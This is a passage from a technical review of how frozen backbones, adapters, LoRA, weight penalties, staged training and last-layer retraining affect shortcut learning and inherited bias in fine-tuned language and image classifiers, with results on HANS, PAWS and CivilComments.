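Training fewer values with adapters made the model follow the text more closely and halved the error rate, but Asian names still caused the most errors, followed by European names. The more accurately the pretrained model predicted a nationality from a name alone, the more often the fine-tuned model wrongly inserted that nationality, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.94 across models and datasets.

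In classification, training fewer parameters can widen differences between groups. *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (2024) compared adapters and LoRA with full fine-tuning on toxic comments, hate speech and biographies. Average accuracy fell by less than 1% for almost all models. Fairness often fell slightly, sometimes fell more, and in a few cases improved. The largest drops were 4.9% for religion in the hate-speech data and 3.5% on the biographies.

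More labelled data can reduce an inherited preference, but it may take a lot. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used LoRA to train one on Llama 3.2 3B and one on Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version ranked words about achievement and independence higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was already present in the pretrained models. It narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without disappearing. In runs with other amounts of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Even that many did not close the gap between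 either model and a third one, Qwen. A frozen backbone would presumably keep more of such a preference than LoRA does, but the study did not test one.

### Frozen features in image classifiers

The most direct comparison of frozen and fully fine-tuned backbones uses image classifiers. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues pretrained a network to classify faces as old or young. Most of the old faces in the pretraining data were men, and most of the young ones were women. The researchers then trained a new output layer on the frozen features, using only pictures of women, half of them old and half young. The classifier still tended to label men as old. The bias remained when the new training data contained equal numbers of men and women in each age group.

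This last result is the image counterpart of the second or third row in the table above. The balanced data provided a training signal to correct the association, but the head did not fully correct it.

In another experiment, the pretraining pictures showed people with dogs but never with cats. The researchers then trained the network further on pictures of dogs and cats without people. Both the frozen and the fully fine-tuned versions remained highly sensitive to the presence of people. Full fine-tuning does not protect against such an association when the new data never contain the cue, which fits what Steed and colleagues found after deleting identity terms. An association deliberately planted in pretrained weights can also survive when those weights are frozen, even if the new training data contradict it.

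In the theory of Kumar and colleagues, freezing helps because it keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs as they were after pretraining. Freezing also preserves unwanted associations from pretraining, so whether it helps or harms depends on what the backbone learned about those inputs.

### A test before training

A developer can look for prior associations before training a classifier. Steed and colleagues gave the pretrained model sentences such as "[identity] person is [blank]" and had it fill in the blank. They took the 20 most likely words, dropped those that named a group, and used a separate sentiment classifier to measure how negative the rest were. Ladhak and colleagues used "[Name] is a citizen of [blank]" in the same way. For a sentiment task, a developer could put directors' names or product types in the first slot.

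A classifier head reads the backbone's vectors and not its guesses for a blank, so a second check is closer to the planned use. It needs a small set of clearly hostile and clearly harmless texts, none of which contains the words under suspicion. The developer trains a head $h$ on the frozen vectors $g_0(x)$ of these texts, then inserts a suspect word $c$ and a comparable neutral word $r$ into the same $n$ harmless sentences and computes the average difference in score:

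$$\Delta(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[h\big(g_0(x_i^{c})\big)-h\big(g_0(x_i^{r})\big)\Big]$$

The head was not trained on any labeled example containing the word, so a clearly positive $\Delta$ suggests a prior association. In the invented example, $\Delta$ would be 1.2 for the second and third rows and 0 for the readable cue. For prompt tuning, the check applies only to the model before training, because the trained prompts will change the vectors.

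A separate probe can show whether the cue can be predicted from the model's frozen embeddings. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trains a small network to predict gender from a CV's structured data and a biography's frozen embedding, once with the original biography and once with gendered words removed. High accuracy means that a head trained on biased labels could use gender, but it does not show that the embedding already associates a job more with one gender.

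A score near zero needs a control, because the probe may be too weak to detect an association. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a linear probe's success depends not only on the model's bias but also on the geometry of the representation, the share of inputs that carry any demographic evidence, and the sample size. Running the same test on a few words with an obvious association, such as common insults, would show whether it can detect anything at all.

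The fill-in test is also an imperfect predictor of a classifier's final bias. In the fully fine-tuned classifiers of Steed and colleagues, its results correlated with final bias at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms, and the fine-tuning data explained most of that correlation. The test should predict bias better when the backbone stays frozen, because training then has fewer ways to override the association, but Steed and colleagues did not test frozen classifiers.

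## Tasks that need features the frozen model does not supply

Premise 4 can fail because a backbone without unwanted associations can still lack features a task needs. Freezing lowered ordinary accuracy by roughly 5 points on the Amazon data and roughly 10 on the Jigsaw data, even though a head could get many of those labels right from the presence of words like "horrible". Sentence-pair tasks require more from the backbone because the label depends on how two sentences relate. On the inference dataset RTE, a linear head on frozen RoBERTa-base scored 17 points lower than full fine-tuning.

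### What a linear head cannot compute

Let $A$ be "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and $B$ "The man is more cheerful than the woman". Each sentence entails itself and contradicts the other. Suppose a frozen backbone turns each sentence into a vector separately, and a linear head scores the pair, with positive scores meaning entailment:

$$f(s_1,s_2)=u^{\top}g_0(s_1)+v^{\top}g_0(s_2)+c$$

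It follows that

$$f(A,A)+f(B,B)=f(A,B)+f(B,A)$$

If the head gives both entailments on the left positive scores, it must also give at least one of the contradictions on the right a positive score. It therefore misclassifies at least one of the four pairs, however good the vectors are.

RoBERTa avoids this limit by processing both sentences together, so its attention layers can compare them and store the result in the pair's vector. But a frozen RoBERTa makes only the comparisons it learned in pretraining, while full fine-tuning can train it to make new ones.

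If the vectors ignore word order, a more complex head doesn't help. Two texts $A$ and $B$ that differ only in word order have the same vector, so any head must give the pairs $(A,A)$ and $(A,B)$ the same label.

### HANS, PAWS and the Scramble Test

Researchers have built three challenge sets from pairs like these, whose sentences share nearly all their words. For each set, the table gives one pair that contradicts the overlap cue.

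| Challenge set | Usual training data | Example | Correct label | Accuracy of always trusting overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | MNLI | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | not entailed | 50% |
| PAWS | QQP | "Can a bad person become good?" / "Can a good person become bad?" | not a paraphrase | about 31% |
| Scramble Test | SNLI | the two "more cheerful" sentences above, $A$ followed by $B$ | contradiction | 50% |

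MNLI and SNLI are large inference datasets with three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated the 30,000 HANS pairs from templates. Besides reordered words, HANS tests two narrower cues. The hypothesis may be an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to entail "The actor danced", or a complete clause within it, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept".

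"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the overlap cue and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could account for them with a rule about negation and keep trusting overlap otherwise. Fine-tuned BERT misclassified every HANS pair in which the subject and object were swapped. Earlier work had shown that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, so the fine-tuned model seems to fail at using that information to compare the sentences.

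The other training sets contain a similar cue. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the comparisons behind the Scramble Test. It reports that only 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report that 80% of QQP pairs with the same words in a different order are paraphrases. They created new pairs by swapping words of the same type and had five people judge each one.

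Ordinary test sets can hide the problem. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) cites several studies in which language models did well on natural language inference data even after researchers scrambled the words in the sentences.

### Before and after few-shot fine-tuning

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) used these sets to compare RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning. They put a gap between the two sentences for the model to fill. For the inference tasks, "Yes" meant entailment, "Maybe" neutral and "No" contradiction. RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in pretraining, so it can do this without task training (zero-shot). They then fine-tuned the model on 512 examples per label, using five random samples of the data. The table gives the median scores.

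| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| All weights | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Lowest 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Lowest 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
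| All weights, with a penalty on changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| All weights and a new classifier head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

The paper's method, which it calls prompt-based, kept the prompt text fixed and trained the model's own weights, so it is not prompt tuning. The last row is not head-only training, because training changed the backbone as well as the head. Only the zero-shot model was completely frozen, and it had learned nothing from the labels.

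Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on MNLI by 33.2 points and lowered average accuracy on HANS by 7.8 points. The average hides a larger change on HANS examples with reordered words, where median accuracy fell below 10% when the cue was wrong and reached 100% when it was right.

Utama and colleagues point out that the zero-shot model did better on HANS than on MNLI. But MNLI has three labels and they scored HANS with two, so random guessing would get 33.3% on MNLI and 50% on HANS. On both, the model covered about a quarter of the distance from chance to a perfect score. Its answers depended less on overlap, but it wasn't especially good at the difficult pairs.

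The PAWS results are harder to interpret. The paper labels them as F1, but calling every pair a paraphrase would give an F1 of about 48 and an accuracy of about 31%, so the fine-tuned model's 29.6 looks more like an accuracy. If the scores are accuracies, the zero-shot model's 51.8 is well below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

### How many layers to freeze

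RoBERTa-large has 24 layers. Freezing the lowest 6 or 12 did not help on HANS. Freezing 18 recovered most of the lost accuracy on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points. On PAWS, freezing 12 layers helped almost as much as freezing 18. On the Scramble Test, freezing 18 layers lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 45.3%, which is less than a model would get by always answering "entailment". Scores below 50% are possible because a model trained on SNLI can also answer "neutral", which is never correct in this test.

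The loss on MNLI is evidence against premise 4. Six trainable layers could not make up for the fixed features below them, at least with 512 examples per label. A linear head on a fully frozen backbone can adapt much less and would probably lose more, though Utama and colleagues did not test one. Prompt tuning could do better than a linear head because it changes what the frozen layers compute.

A penalty on weight changes worked better than freezing overall. During training, the researchers minimised

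$$L=\alpha L_{\mathrm{FT}}+(1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $L_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta_i$ is a weight and $\theta_i^{*}$ is its pretrained value. They set $\lambda$ to 5,000 and gradually raised $\alpha$, so the task had more influence towards the end of training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this added 5.4 points on HANS, 7.5 on PAWS and 5.3 on the Scramble Test, and cost at most 1.6 points on the original datasets. Restricting every weight a little thus preserved more of the task accuracy than fixing most of them completely, as it did on the Amazon and Jigsaw data.

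Fine-tuning also lowered HANS accuracy in RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT, and with three other prompts. When the number of examples was fixed, accuracy on pairs that contradict the cue dropped early in training and then levelled off. Utama and colleagues therefore attribute the drop more to the number of examples than to the number of training steps.

### Full fine-tuning with more data

With much more data, full fine-tuning made the same model more robust than it had been before fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all 393,000 MNLI examples, compared with the 1,536 that Utama and colleagues used. Its mean accuracy on HANS over five runs was 77.1%, 14.5 points above the zero-shot result. The researchers trained their models for up to 20 epochs and chose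 the best version by ordinary accuracy alone.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Tu and colleagues attribute the gains on HANS to a small number of counterexamples. MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261, so the two counts must use different criteria. To test this explanation, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of random examples had no such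 effect.

Training for longer also helped. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three epochs but kept improving on HANS until around the tenth, because it was slower to learn the counterexamples. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off would miss this improvement.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, examined both effects more closely. They fine-tuned each model six times and compared its median results after one and six epochs. The HANS figures below cover only pairs in which the second sentence reorders words from the first. The overlap cue gives the right answer for half of these pairs.

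| Model | Epochs | MNLI | HANS, cue right | HANS, cue wrong | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the overlap cue by subtracting accuracy on pairs where the cue is wrong from accuracy on pairs where it is right. BERT-base's reliance fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but its average accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, so it mostly stopped relying on overlap without learning to classify the pairs. RoBERTa-base did learn to classify them, and its average accuracy rose by almost 33 points.

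They attribute part of the advantage of larger models to pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, larger versions were only 4 to 8% better than smaller ones, as measured by perplexity, at predicting the words of ordinary sentences, but 15 to 33% better on improbable sentences. This suggests, but does not prove, that larger models also learn better from rare counterexamples.

### When fine-tuning has enough counterexamples

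A rough calculation helps to reconcile these results with those of Utama and colleagues. About two thirds of MNLI's 393,000 examples, or 262,000, are not entailments. A random sample of 512 neutral pairs and 512 contradictions would then contain on average

$$1{,}024\times\frac{727}{262{,}000}\approx 2.8$$

of the 727 counterexamples. Extra epochs on such a sample mostly repeat the evidence for the cue. On the full dataset, they give the model more time to learn from hundreds of exceptions.

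The number of counterexamples needed depends on the task. QQP has only 247 of the PAWS kind, and none of the models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned on QQP alone passed 43% on PAWS. PAWS is also harder to learn than HANS. When they trained models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

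Related data can make a few counterexamples more effective. Training BERT-base on QQP and three inference datasets (MNLI, SNLI and HANS) raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When 228 of the counterexamples in QQP were removed, the same combination reached only 38.2%.

Giving unusual examples more weight also helps. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on all the data, then again on examples that a simple bag-of-words model had failed to learn or had learned and forgotten. The second round raised accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS and from 34.5% to 48.8% on PAWS, and lowered it by less than two points on MNLI and QQP. A second round on the same number of random MNLI examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%.

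### When the representation lacks the relation

Training on counterexamples helps only if the classifier can represent what distinguishes them. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on QQP. A bag-of-words model, which records words and adjacent word pairs but not the structure of the whole sentence, improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS.

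DecAtt, a model that matches the words of two sentences without regard to order, scored 57.1% on the PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. It scored 68.6% with the same method of comparing sentences but word vectors from a network that reads the whole sentence in order.

Dasgupta and colleagues found the same with InferSent, an older sentence encoder. After training on SNLI alone, it scored 45.4% on all their comparisons. After they retrained it with 40,000 comparison pairs added, it scored more than 99%, and its accuracy on SNLI stayed at about 85%. The architecture could represent the relation, but the encoder learned to do so only when the training data required it. If the original encoder had been frozen, the new pairs could have changed only the head.

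A frozen transformer lies between these examples. It has access to word order, but may not have combined the two sentences in the way the label requires. Even if the relation is present in its features, the head may rely on overlap because overlap is easier to extract. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) cites evidence that pretrained models tend to generalise from features that probes can extract more easily.

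Removing word overlap from the features would not solve this problem, because a model has to match words before it can tell whether their roles have changed. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats overlap as a cue that the task partly needs, unlike stray punctuation. On artificial data, such cues remained easy to extract from trained models even when the cues no longer predicted the label.

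Whether freezing helps thus depends on both the training data and the frozen features. The table shows what these studies suggest for each combination.

| | Few counterexamples | Many counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Relation easy to read from frozen vectors | Freezing can preserve it, but the head may still choose overlap | A head can learn it, so full fine-tuning may add little |
| Relation hard to read from frozen vectors | Full fine-tuning tends to learn overlap, and a frozen classifier does poorly too | Full fine-tuning can learn the relation, while a frozen classifier cannot |

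A developer could find out which row applies by training a head on the frozen model's vectors for PAWS pairs and testing it on new pairs. If the head fails, a more varied training set will not fix the frozen classifier.

### Larger language models

Larger models may need fewer counterexamples. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared seven OPT models from 2022, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They either fine-tuned each model on 16 examples or put the same number of solved examples in its input, which leaves the weights unchanged. After fine-tuning the models on MNLI or RTE, they tested them on the reordered-word pairs in HANS.

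Keeping the weights fixed gave no general advantage. With RTE examples, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion, but trailed by 2 points at 30 billion. With MNLI examples in the input, only the largest model generalised well to HANS, and it did so in four of ten runs.

Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples. The smallest models improved on the original task but still did poorly on HANS, much as Utama and colleagues had found. Larger models improved on both. Counterexamples alone can't easily explain this, because 128 random MNLI examples would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 727 counterexamples. Pretraining may have made the relation easier for larger models to use. If so, a frozen classifier could benefit too, but Mosbach and colleagues did not train heads on frozen features. On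 paraphrases, model size made no clear difference, and most models scored close to what they would get by always giving the more common answer.

The fine-tuned models still varied widely between runs and between stages of the same run. For a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 randomly chosen challenge examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full challenge set during training. A developer could therefore use a small set of counterexamples to choose between versions of a model, even if there are too few to train on.

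## Partial remedies: balanced data, soft constraints and staged training

Freezing the backbone leaves two problems. The head may still learn a shortcut that the features already encode (premise 3). Better training data can prevent this. The features may also be too poor for the task (premise 4). Fixing this requires training the backbone, which brings back the risk that freezing was meant to remove. The table lists ways to handle one or both problems.

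| Remedy | What training can change | Premise it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, head trained on balanced data | the head | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on biased data, then a new head trained on balanced data | all weights, then the head again | 3 and 4 |
| Penalty on changes to the backbone | all weights, but only a little | 4, while weakening 2 |
| Head first, then all weights | all weights, but the features move less | 4, while weakening 2 |
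| Removing a suspected shortcut from each update | all directions but one in each adapted weight matrix | 4, while keeping part of 2 |

### Deep feature reweighting

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes deep feature reweighting, a four-step method that retrains only the head after biased fine-tuning.

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the biased data in the ordinary way.
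2. Discard the head and freeze the backbone.
3. Sort a held-out dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Keep the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group.
4. Train a new linear head on the frozen vectors of these examples.

The researchers repeat the last two steps with ten random samples and average the resulting weights. They also penalise the absolute size of the weights, which sets many to zero. Without this penalty, a head trained on so few examples could fit them using irrelevant features.

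The balanced set can be small. In MultiNLI (MNLI above), splitting each of the three labels by whether a pair contains a negation word gives six groups. The smallest held-out group, entailed pairs with a negation word, has 613 pairs, so the balanced set has 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs, compared with about 206,000 for training the backbone. Half of the pairs under each label in the balanced set contain a negation word, so its presence no longer helps to predict the label.

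The held-out data matter because a network fits its training examples unusually closely, so the features of a counterexample from the training set can differ from those of a new one. In a task about hair colour in portraits, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 80.7% accuracy on the worst group when they trained the head on pictures already used to train the network, and 88.3% when they used held-out pictures.

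For text, they used BERT on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, the collection of online comments that Jigsaw is also drawn from. The cue in CivilComments is a mention of any of eight identity categories, such as "Muslim" or "female". Group DRO, the comparison method in the table, trains the whole model with extra weight on the groups where its loss is highest, so it requires a group label for every training example.

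| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, mean | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| New head on balanced data | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

The gain on MultiNLI is smaller but easier to interpret. MultiNLI's three labels are about equally common, so balancing the groups mainly changes how often negation appears with each label. In CivilComments, only about 11% of the training comments are toxic. A balanced set raises that to half, which makes the new head more likely to label any comment toxic. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, this alone would raise its accuracy and lower mean accuracy. The 14.5-point gain may therefore come in large part from balancing the labels, and less from reducing reliance on the cue.

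*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* repeats the procedure and reports gains from about 67% to 73% on MultiNLI and from about 61% to 79% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result uses broader groups, so it is not comparable with the table. The paper also reports that, after their heads were retrained, models trained with Group DRO and similar methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by at most one or two points. Most of the advantage of these methods therefore seems to come from the head rather than from better features.

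### Whether biased fine-tuning damages the features

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning learns the intended feature well enough, and that the errors come from the weight the head gives to the cue. Chew and colleagues disagree, because in their experiments the representations of "movie" and "book" moved towards words of blame and praise, and training a new head did not recover all the lost accuracy.

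The two sides studied shortcuts of very different strength. The table's shares for MultiNLI and CivilComments are calculated from the group sizes in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

| Training data | Cue | Label | Share with this label if the cue is present | Share if it is absent | Texts with the cue but another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | negation word | contradiction | 76% | 30% | 3,513 |
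| CivilComments | identity category | toxic | 16% | 8% | 90,337 |
| Amazon, biased | "movie" | negative | 100% | not reported | 0 |
| Jigsaw, biased | "people" | toxic | 100% | not reported | 0 |

A model that relies on the cue in MultiNLI gets thousands of training pairs wrong, and it can reduce this loss only by learning something better. In the biased Amazon data, a model that relies on "movie" makes no errors on the reviews that contain the word. Good features after training on MultiNLI therefore don't show that features would stay good under the stronger bias in the Amazon data.

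Evidence on perfect shortcuts comes from image classifiers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the backbone on data with every counterexample removed, then trained the head on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is the cue, and from 21.7% to 89.0% on the portraits. Both results are about as good as those of Group DRO, which used the counterexamples throughout training.

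The network may have learned these features before the biased training and kept them. The Waterbirds network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that includes birds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports 88.2% for a balanced head on such a network before any training on Waterbirds. The first version of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues described results from untrained features as poor, so the exact figure probably depends on how the head is trained.

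Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a control on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the cue, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then trained a new head on balanced pictures with both halves. The head reached 92.5% accuracy on bottom halves showing a 7 or a 9 and 92.1% on those showing a coat or a dress, although the backbone had never learned either task. With cars and trucks, it reached only 61.4%. A good result from a retrained head can therefore come from general-purpose features. Measuring what fine-tuning contributed requires retraining a head on the backbone both before and after fine-tuning.

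*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* makes this comparison for many image networks. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning brought little or no improvement for most of them. On the portraits, satellite images and chest X-rays, it improved worst-group results for every network, so its benefit there outweighed any damage from the biased data. The study reports similar results for text on MultiNLI. These results also show the limit of combining a frozen backbone with balanced data. Balanced data repair premise 3, but a head cannot use information that the features do not express.

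On the Amazon data, fine-tuning may have less to add, because frozen RoBERTa already represents opinions fairly well. The best retrained head failed to recover 6.7 points on Amazon and 4.2 on Jigsaw. This shortfall may reflect real damage, but part of it may come from the head itself. Chew and colleagues trained the head on a random unbiased sample without equalising the groups, and texts without the planted words don't penalise a head for relying on them. The unrecovered points are therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the damage.

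Both sides could be right about their own data. To settle the matter, someone would have to vary the strength of the bias within one text dataset and, at each strength, train a balanced head before and after fine-tuning.

Some of the lost information may also remain lower in the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard important attributes towards the last layer. They retrain the classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains for the worst-performing group on several standard benchmarks. This fits Durrani and colleagues' finding that the lower layers of fine-tuned language models keep more of their original groupings.

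A balanced set also corrects only the cues that someone has identified and labelled. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical and other data. They found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Penalties on changes to the backbone

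A developer without balanced data can train the whole model but make changes to the backbone costly. Chew and colleagues minimise the ordinary training loss plus a penalty:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{task}}+\lambda R$$

They use two versions of $R$. The output penalty compares the vector of each token with the one that the pretrained model gives it:

$$R_{\mathrm{out}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(1-\cos\big(g_\theta(w_m),\,g_{\theta_0}(w_m)\big)\Big)$$

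Here $w_1,\ldots,w_M$ are the tokens of a training text, and $g_\theta(w_m)$ is the vector of a token under the current weights $\theta$. The weight penalty compares the weights themselves:

$$R_{\mathrm{weights}}=\sum_j(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$$

With $\lambda=0$, both versions are ordinary fine-tuning. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the weight penalty approaches a frozen backbone with a trainable head.

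Even a strong weight penalty is less restrictive than freezing. Suppose that moving one weight by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the task loss by $s\delta$. The penalty adds $\lambda\delta^2$, so the best move is $\delta=s/2\lambda$, which lowers the total loss by $s^2/4\lambda$, a positive amount for every $\lambda$. The first small steps away from the pretrained weights add almost no penalty, but freezing rules them all out. If many small steps together make opinions easier to read, the classifier gains accuracy while each weight stays near its starting value.

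The calculation does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A shortcut with a steep slope $s$ moves the weights further than an intended feature with a shallow slope. Yet on the Amazon data, the weight penalty led to higher robust accuracy than either full fine-tuning or a frozen backbone, probably because the small changes strengthened the intended feature, so the head gained less from using the shortcut.

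The output penalty also works against single-word shortcuts because it penalizes one large change more than many small ones. For small angles, $1-\cos\varphi$ grows with the square of the angle. Turning the vectors of ten tokens by 6 degrees each adds 10 × 0.0055 = 0.055 to the penalty, while turning one token's vector by 60 degrees adds 0.5, about nine times as much. Moving "movie" all the way from "film" to "disappointing" therefore incurs a large penalty. A shortcut based on style can spread over a whole text through slight adjustments to many words, so the output penalty should protect less well against it, though Chew and colleagues tested only single words.

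The two penalties also cover different inputs. The output penalty applies only to tokens in the training texts, so the model's handling of a word that never occurs there can change without being penalized directly. The weight penalty restricts the model on all inputs, though a small change in the weights can still have a large effect on some of them. Research on poisoned training data, in which someone plants a cue on purpose, uses similar remedies, such as retraining on clean data and limiting weight changes.

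### Training the head before the backbone

Staged training first fits the head on the frozen backbone, then trains all the weights. It needs neither a penalty nor balanced data. Kumar and colleagues proposed it to combine the strengths of freezing and full fine-tuning. In their image experiments, it was about 1 percentage point more accurate than full fine-tuning on images from the training distribution and about 10 points more accurate on images from a shifted distribution.

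Tomihari and Sato's kernel formula explains the benefit. A random head changes the features a lot because it makes large errors on nearly every text. A fitted head makes large errors only where the existing features were not good enough, so training the backbone mostly corrects those cases.

A head that has learned a shortcut also makes few errors on the biased data. Suppose a frozen backbone gives each review two numbers, and the fitted head weights the first by 1 and the second by 3. The first number represents opinion (1 for praise, −1 for blame), and the second represents the cue (1 if the review contains "book", otherwise 0). A logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability that the review is positive. The table gives the size of the error on three reviews.

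| Review | Opinion | Cue | Error with a head of zero weights | Error with the fitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, contains "book" | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Positive, no "book" | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Negative, contains "book" | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The third review is a counterexample that would strongly push the second stage to correct the shortcut, but the biased Amazon data contain no such review. Of the reviews they do contain, only the second kind still has a sizeable error, and its correction goes in the wrong direction. The push on a review's features is the error multiplied by the head's weights, here 0.27 × (1, 3) = (0.27, 0.81). If we ignore the influence of other texts, the backbone learns to make a favourable review look a little more like praise and much more like a review that contains "book".

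In this way, the backbone learns the head's shortcut. Chew and colleagues saw a similar result after ordinary fine-tuning, which moved the representations of "book" and words of praise close together. Staged training is therefore not necessarily worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but its smaller changes to the features do not show that the shortcut is absent. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Tomihari and Sato tested staged training with a planted shortcut.

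Balanced data in the first stage would give the backbone a better starting head. But if the second stage uses biased data, using the shortcut cue lowers the training loss again, and the head can relearn it. A penalty during the second stage or a final retraining of the head on balanced data would address this but complicate the procedure.

### Why low-rank updates can still learn a shortcut

LoRA restricts the form of the change instead of its size. Its correction to a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices:

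$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. A correction of rank 1, the smallest possible, has 1,536.

A rank-1 correction may be enough to encode a shortcut. It has the form $uv^{\top}$ and adds $u(v^{\top}x)$ to the matrix's output for an input vector $x$. Suppose $v$ points along the vector for "movie" and $u$ along a direction that the head scores as negative. The correction then has a large effect on "movie" and little effect on words whose vectors are nearly at right angles to it. The intended feature can be harder to fit into a rank-1 correction, especially if it depends on how two sentences relate, so a tight limit on rank may restrict learning of the task more than learning of the shortcut.

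### Removing a shortcut component during fine-tuning

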